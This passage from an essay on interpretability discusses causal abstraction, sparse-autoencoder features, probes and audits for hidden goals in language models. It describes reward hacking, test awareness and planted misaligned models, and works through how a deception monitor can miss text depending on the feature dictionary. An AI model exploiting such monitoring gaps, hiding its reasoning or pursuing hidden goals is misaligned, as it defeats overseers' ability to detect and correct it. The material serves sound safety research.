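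In gpt-oss too, a subspace could control the model's verdict without predicting correctness. In some later layers, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 percent of the time, but reading it on new languages predicted correctness no better than reading a random subspace. Perhaps the subspace in those layers holds the answer the model is about to give, whether or not it is right. Two earlier layers predicted correctness better, although their IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64.

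This is a limited test of the generalisation argument, because the "algorithm" had only one inner variable, the verdict. An algorithm with several steps makes more predictions and might do better. But the results show that a variable can control a model's output almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting its mistakes.

### Three kinds of causal claim

Pearl's causal ladder helps separate the kinds of evidence that these experiments combine. Joshi and colleagues illustrate its three rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be an activation and y the model's response, either refusal or compliance.

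| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: h predicts refusal | Records in which p(y given h) differs from p(y) | Whether the model uses h |
| Interventional: changing h changes how often the model refuses | Runs in which researchers set h themselves | Whether other mechanisms also produce refusals, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: the model would have refused this particular prompt if h had been different | The original run, the change to h, and an account of what else to hold fixed | What would happen with other prompts |

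Huang and colleagues' search for a variable is interventional. Counterfactual simulation is also interventional, despite its name, because it averages the effects of swaps over many other inputs. The finding that its scores track correct answers is observational. A high score is a good reason to trust an answer, but it doesn't show that the variable's state made the answer correct.

Joshi and colleagues deny that ordinary patching supports counterfactual claims. Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activation for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that an answer requires a structural model of the hidden factors behind the original run. This seems too strict for a question about the activation itself. If nothing in the run is random, we can repeat it with the same weights and prompt, replace the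 activation, and read the output. But this doesn't settle what would have happened if the model had represented a different *location*, because many changes to the activation might count as that. To choose among them, we need to know how the network implements the location variable.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as belonging on a higher rung than their evidence.

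Evidence from higher on the causal ladder doesn't by itself justify predictions about new inputs. An intervention can work on every prompt in a test set and still fail on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Even a well-supported counterfactual concerns only one case. To apply a causal result to a new setting, we also need reasons to think that the relevant relations are the same there. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call this the problem of transportability.

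### Which new inputs

Every prediction test requires someone to choose the new inputs. Huang and colleagues chose changes that don't affect how a model ought to solve the task, such as a different currency symbol. They define new inputs relative to the task because they usually can't inspect a model's training data, and wouldn't know which features of the data mattered if they could. But such a change may still affect how the network solves the task, since it might have learned a separate procedure for each currency.

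The choice of new inputs can decide which account predicts best. Joshi and colleagues note that a feature that seems to represent honesty may represent formality if the two go together in the examples. Since more examples of the same kind won't separate them, the feature has to be tested on informal honest statements and formal lies. They make a similar argument against researchers who want to judge interpretability purely by success on practical test tasks. Such success supports a wider conclusion only if no other explanation could pass the test but fail where it matters. In the code experiments, Qwen3-Coder's subspace generalised across programming languages but not across benchmarks, so a claim that a variable "generalises" means little until we name the range of inputs.

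### When two accounts generalise equally well

We can't tell from the child's success with arrows whether the child uses M or the other circuit, M*, which computes the answer from all four objects in one step. Once the child treats "up" and "down" as values of the third and fourth objects, both circuits give the same answers. Testing the child on another set of objects won't distinguish the circuits either if the child encodes that set in the same way.

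Further training might distinguish M from M*. Suppose we write each step as a table of outputs, then change the rule so that the second pair counts as matching only if both objects are 1. In M, this changes only the (0,0) entry in B₂'s table. In M*, it changes four of the sixteen entries in the answer's table, one for each possible first pair. If a learner corrects one entry after a single example, it will get all four cases right if it follows M but still get three wrong if it follows M*.

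This prediction assumes that the learner changes the right table. Someone who follows M could also repair the single example by changing an entry for B₁ or for the final comparison, which would give different results on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that predictions about further training require knowledge of how a system learns. Morrison's proposal to identify algorithms by learning speed requires the same knowledge. Researchers still know little about how language models learn. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that researchers are repeatedly surprised by how models generalise and rely on heuristics to predict it.

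### Predicting without a mechanism

Some of those heuristics predict well without identifying any step of the computation. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples to misbehave in other areas too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far a prompt's activation is from the average activation of the training examples in the model before that training. In all twelve settings tested, prompts further from this average were less likely to produce misaligned behaviour after training.

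Campos and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen3-Coder's activations at the end of the programming problem, before the model had written any code. When the language stayed the same, the classifier predicted whether the finished program would pass its tests about as well as one that had access to the program (0.891 against 0.886). Much of what it detected must have been the problem's difficulty. Even the causal methods' advantage in predicting verdicts came mostly from identifying problems on which the model judges badly. They were weak at telling good verdicts from bad ones within the same problem.

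Researchers can also use circuits to make predictions without interpreting them. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted a circuit for each class of object in 48 image classifiers. Their score compares these circuits without considering what they compute. It rises when a class keeps the same circuit across styles of image and falls when different classes have similar circuits. The score ranked the classifiers by accuracy on unfamiliar styles with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best measure of similarity between activations. The team assumed that stable circuits are linked to accuracy and checked this by experiment, but proved it only for the limiting case of perfect accuracy.

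Successful prediction is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism unless the prediction depends on the mechanism's details. M makes such predictions when it specifies how the answer will change if we set B₂ by hand on a pair of arrows, which a measure of distance or difficulty cannot do. Huang et al. and Campos et al. compared causal variables with other features, and their results support using causal variables to anticipate mistakes. Neither group compared two rival algorithms for the same task, so they did not test whether we can use prediction on new inputs to determine which of two algorithms a language model runs.

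## Which decomposition matters for alignment

People who check an AI system for dangerous behaviour often have to give a verdict while several decompositions of the system are still possible. Sometimes all of them lead to the same verdict, depending mostly on the task. How much we should trust that verdict depends partly on what we think features are.

### Three views of features

Realists think a network has one true set of features, whether or not anyone has found it. On this view, if two dictionaries of features differ, at least one contains mistakes. People who hope to confirm that a model will never lie by checking all of its features are relying on this kind of realism.

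A realist doesn't have to think that SAE features are a network's real units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the network's own neurons and circuits are its building blocks. Earlier researchers could interpret very few neurons in language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Functions that looked unrelated had often developed from a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

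If this working hypothesis holds up, there is much less reason to train dictionaries. It still wouldn't establish realism, because a neuron that people can describe may affect later layers only in combination with others, and because the percentage depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges.

Instrumentalists judge a decomposition by how useful it is. Paulo and Belrose concluded from their experiments with random seeds that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a universal list of what the model truly uses. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism takes a similar view of science in general, holding that we can accept a theory because it predicts what we observe, without believing in the hidden things it describes.

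Joshi and colleagues apply this to SAEs, and one of their examples shows why the caution is reasonable. A simple classifier could read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97 percent accuracy. But similar classifiers could also learn randomly assigned labels, and removing the part-of-speech information barely affected BERT's ability to predict words. The analogy with van Fraassen is imperfect, because he was cautious about things nobody can observe, whereas researchers can read and set every number in a network and are unsure only how to group them.

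Pluralists think several decompositions can be correct, each for its own purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defends a related view about explanations that pick out the parts of an input behind a decision. One common test checks whether the chosen words are enough to support the model's prediction. Another checks whether the prediction weakens when those words are deleted. The two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both tests can be legitimate, because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. The setting can narrow the choice. For example, US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, which justifies some choices of test but leaves others open.

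Realists, instrumentalists and pluralists would all give up the same claims after a failed experiment. If someone claims that zeroing a latent will stop a behaviour and the behaviour continues, the claim fails on any view of features. The three camps disagree when experiments don't decide between two dictionaries. Realists think there is still a fact about which is right, instrumentalists see no need for one, and pluralists first check whether the two dictionaries were used to answer the same question. They also disagree about what a missing latent means. It would show that the network lacks the property if the dictionary were the one true list of features, but if the dictionary is an instrument, it shows only that this dictionary doesn't detect the property.

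### Detecting a known property

Suppose we want to detect requests with harmful intent and have labelled examples. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. It needs no decomposition. If we rewrite the activation x as Mx, for any invertible matrix M, we can replace the probe's weights w with (M⁻¹)ᵀw and get the same weighted sum. Detection therefore works equally well with the right features or with an invertible linear mixture of them, which is why Joshi and colleagues class it as the least demanding task.

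Dictionaries might still help on unfamiliar data, because a probe that reads only a few latents has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested this on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, which included kinds of jailbreak that the training prompts lacked.

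The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents could, and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary linear probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts when the team gave it the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, so the SAE seems to discard some relevant information. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find and remove misleading patterns in the data that the linear probe might otherwise have learned.

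Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

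Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to training data that didn't determine which features should carry over to new cases. That can't fully explain Google DeepMind's result, because the linear probe was trained on the same examples and generalized.

More recent detectors also work without a dictionary. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, quickly enough for real-time use. A probe can show that some internal signal accompanies the cheating, but not that the model knows it is cheating, as the title claims. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons, chosen without labelled examples, as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labels. When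 labels are available, it matters little for detection which decomposition is the network's own.

### Finding an unknown property

Nobody can train a probe for a property they haven't thought of. A dictionary supplies candidates without needing labeled data, which is the best argument for using SAEs to discover concepts rather than to act on known ones. Mistakes also do less harm in discovery, because a meaningless latent only wastes some of a researcher's time, and a separate experiment can confirm a promising one. Even disagreement between seeds is useful, because a dictionary trained from a second seed may contain an interpretable latent that the first one lacks.

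Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a small discovery of this kind when they used SAE latents to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But they think they could plausibly have found this without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got results similar to those from SAEs when they used simple methods to look for accidental patterns and poor data. SAEs therefore look better suited to discovery than to detection, though these studies don't show that they are the best tool for discovery.

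Anthropic's audits in 2026 used a newer tool for the same purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so this method too could produce a description that is misleading even though the activation can be rebuilt from it accurately.

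The team used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it hadn't written so. They then checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate trial, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

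Other tools are closer to the raw network. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer, and no sparse dictionary, to read out the concepts a model is using at that layer.

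The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both lowered their ambitions for complete decompositions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. One reason is that auditors can learn less from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's team now works on monitoring activations directly and on tracing the causes of particular incidents. Both tasks require leads that someone can follow up,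 but not a complete list of features.

### Editing behaviour

To change what a model does, we need to edit a part of the activation that later layers use. But an edit can work through a normally dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't guarantee that we have found the model's usual mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that different edits need different amounts of detail. To steer a model towards politeness, it may be enough to know the subspace that politeness occupies, regardless of which axes we choose within it. Changing one stored fact requires separating that fact from its neighbours, so the choice of dictionary matters a great deal. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, three dictionaries reconstructed the same activation exactly, but ablating "labrador" left a different remainder in each.

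We can know when a latent is active without knowing what changing it will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. This favours decompositions that describe how the next layers use an activation over those that only reconstruct it.

An edit can also control behaviour without removing its source. Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", which is supposed to make them forget hazardous knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide it instead. Joshi and colleagues mention edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. If an edit is meant for safety, the editor needs evidence beyond a dictionary that the change holds up in such cases.

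### One "deception" latent or ten

Joshi and colleagues ask whether a "deception feature" would be something the model really represents or a useful fiction. We can sometimes settle a safety question without answering theirs, if we can translate a conclusion reached with one dictionary of features into the terms of another.

Let u be the direction in which activations move when a model deceives someone, and c₁ to c₁₀ the directions for ten subjects, such as medicine and money. All have length one and are at right angles to one another. Two dictionaries both have a latent for each subject. The first also has a single "deception" latent along u. The second instead has ten narrower latents, "deception about medicine" along (u + c₁)/√2 and so on. If weights can't be negative, each dictionary has exactly one way to rebuild each of these activations:

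| Text | Activation | "Deception" in the first dictionary | Largest of the ten in the second | Sum of the ten, divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, about medicine | u + c₁ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Deceptive, about all ten subjects a little | u + 0.1(c₁ + … + c₁₀) | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Honest, about medicine | c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a latent exceeds ½. With the first dictionary, it catches both deceptive texts. With the second, it misses the text that touches on every subject, because none of the ten latents is active enough. If we add the ten and divide by √2, the monitor catches both texts again. Changing the dictionary therefore doesn't change the monitor's verdict, as long as we convert the rule along with the latents.

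Edits need more care. Zeroing "deception" in the first text leaves c₁, so the model still processes a text about medicine. Zeroing "deception about medicine" leaves nothing, so any change in the model's answer might come from losing the subject. This edit also has no effect on deception about money. To reproduce the first dictionary's edit with the second, we would have to replace each narrow latent with a matching amount of its subject.

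Some negative findings also hold under either dictionary. If the second dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly and all ten latents stay at zero on a set of texts, the first dictionary's "deception" latent must also be zero on those texts. But this finding covers only those texts. An inspector who searches the second dictionary for a deception latent may see one latent for certain texts about medicine and another for certain texts about money, and never notice what the texts have in common. A conclusion that the model has no feature for deception would then depend on which dictionary the inspector used.

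### Ruling out a hidden goal

A single well-tested example can show that a model has a dangerous goal. An inspector who uses a dictionary to show that the model has no such goal must assume that the dictionary covers everything the network uses, that the goal would appear as a latent, and that someone would recognise the goal from its latents. The ten narrow latents show how the last assumption can fail.

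Coverage is doubtful because the usual tests measure averages. If a dictionary omits a feature that is active in one text in a million, and the model's loss on that text rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005, which is too small for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still change the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem has the same limitation, since it guarantees recovery only of features that are common enough. A dictionary is therefore likely to omit a goal that matters only in rare circumstances.

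Even a complete list of features might not be enough, because a goal could consist in how ordinary features interact. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would have to interact through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. Some connections between them would therefore be accidental by-products. Two features that never occur together can look strongly linked, so the connections are not a reliable guide to what a model would do in an untested situation.

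Researchers can measure how often a method fails by planting a goal in a model and asking auditors to find it, as Anthropic did with a deliberately misaligned model. Such tests provide the most direct evidence available about missed goals, but a goal that arises in ordinary training may leave different traces from a planted one.

Outside auditors may have no decomposition to inspect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report have to rely on the developer's account of what its tools found, and can't train a second dictionary to check it.

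The dispute about realism matters in practice mainly when someone infers from a list of features that a network lacks a particular goal. That inference requires believing that the list is complete, or at least that it contains everything dangerous, which is close to what realists believe. An instrumentalist can run a monitor or look for leads without worrying about what the latents really are.

### Claims that hold across decompositions

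A cautious auditor might trust only the claims that hold in every acceptable decomposition. Researchers have discussed a similar idea for Rashomon sets, which are sets of different models that perform about equally well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of such a set. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of models that predict actions in traffic, proposes looking for a "consensus explanation" of the features that are most consistently important across the set, and treating variation between explanations as a measure of uncertainty. An auditor has only one network, so they would compare different dictionaries for that network instead of different models.

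Joshi and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the rule. If one solution has separate latents for speech and music, and an equally good one blends them, the training objective doesn't determine what either latent means. Only what stays the same in every equally good solution has a settled meaning. They connect this to structuralism, the view that science gives us knowledge of relations rather than of things in themselves. For example, Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same shapes differently.

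Under the rule, an auditor's conclusions don't depend on the random seed or the sparsity penalty. With the two deception dictionaries, the auditor could still claim that a given text's activation has a component along u, because either dictionary can express that. Claiming that the model has one general variable for deception would require evidence from the later layers.

Accepting a claim only if it holds in every dictionary takes a lot of work, because someone has to train the dictionaries and work out how to convert the claim from each to the others. The rule also rejects many true findings. If each of ten dictionaries independently has a 90 percent chance of including a real feature, all ten include it only 35 percent of the time. Requiring at least seven of the ten raises the chance of accepting the feature to about 99 percent but lets in more artefacts.

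The auditor must also decide which decompositions are acceptable. If they include decompositions that rely on unrestricted translations, they include the lookup tables from the theorem on causal abstraction, and very few claims about the algorithm will hold in every acceptable decomposition. If they include only SAEs trained by one recipe, the claims that hold in all of them may reflect the recipe. Shanklin and colleagues advise justifying the choice of test by what the explanation is for, and I think that advice applies here.

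Shared blind spots are the most serious problem, and they most weaken claims that something is absent. Suppose each of ten dictionaries has a 50 percent chance of missing a hidden goal. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw hides the goal from all of them, the overall chance is just over 5 percent, and adding more dictionaries cannot bring it below 5 percent.

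In Google DeepMind's experiment, for example, the team tried several ways of training SAEs on conversations. The resulting SAEs all did about equally well, but none matched the linear probe. An auditor who trusted the SAEs' agreement would have underestimated how much information about harmful intent that layer's activations contain. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not treat harmful intent as a single concept, but all the SAEs lost some of that information.

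Changing the method is therefore more valuable than changing the seed. When SAEs, individual neurons, a decomposition of the weights and experiments on behaviour all support a claim, the evidence depends on fewer shared assumptions. These methods can still all miss the goal if the auditor runs them on the same texts and none of those texts brings it out. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Repeatedly inspecting and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet will.
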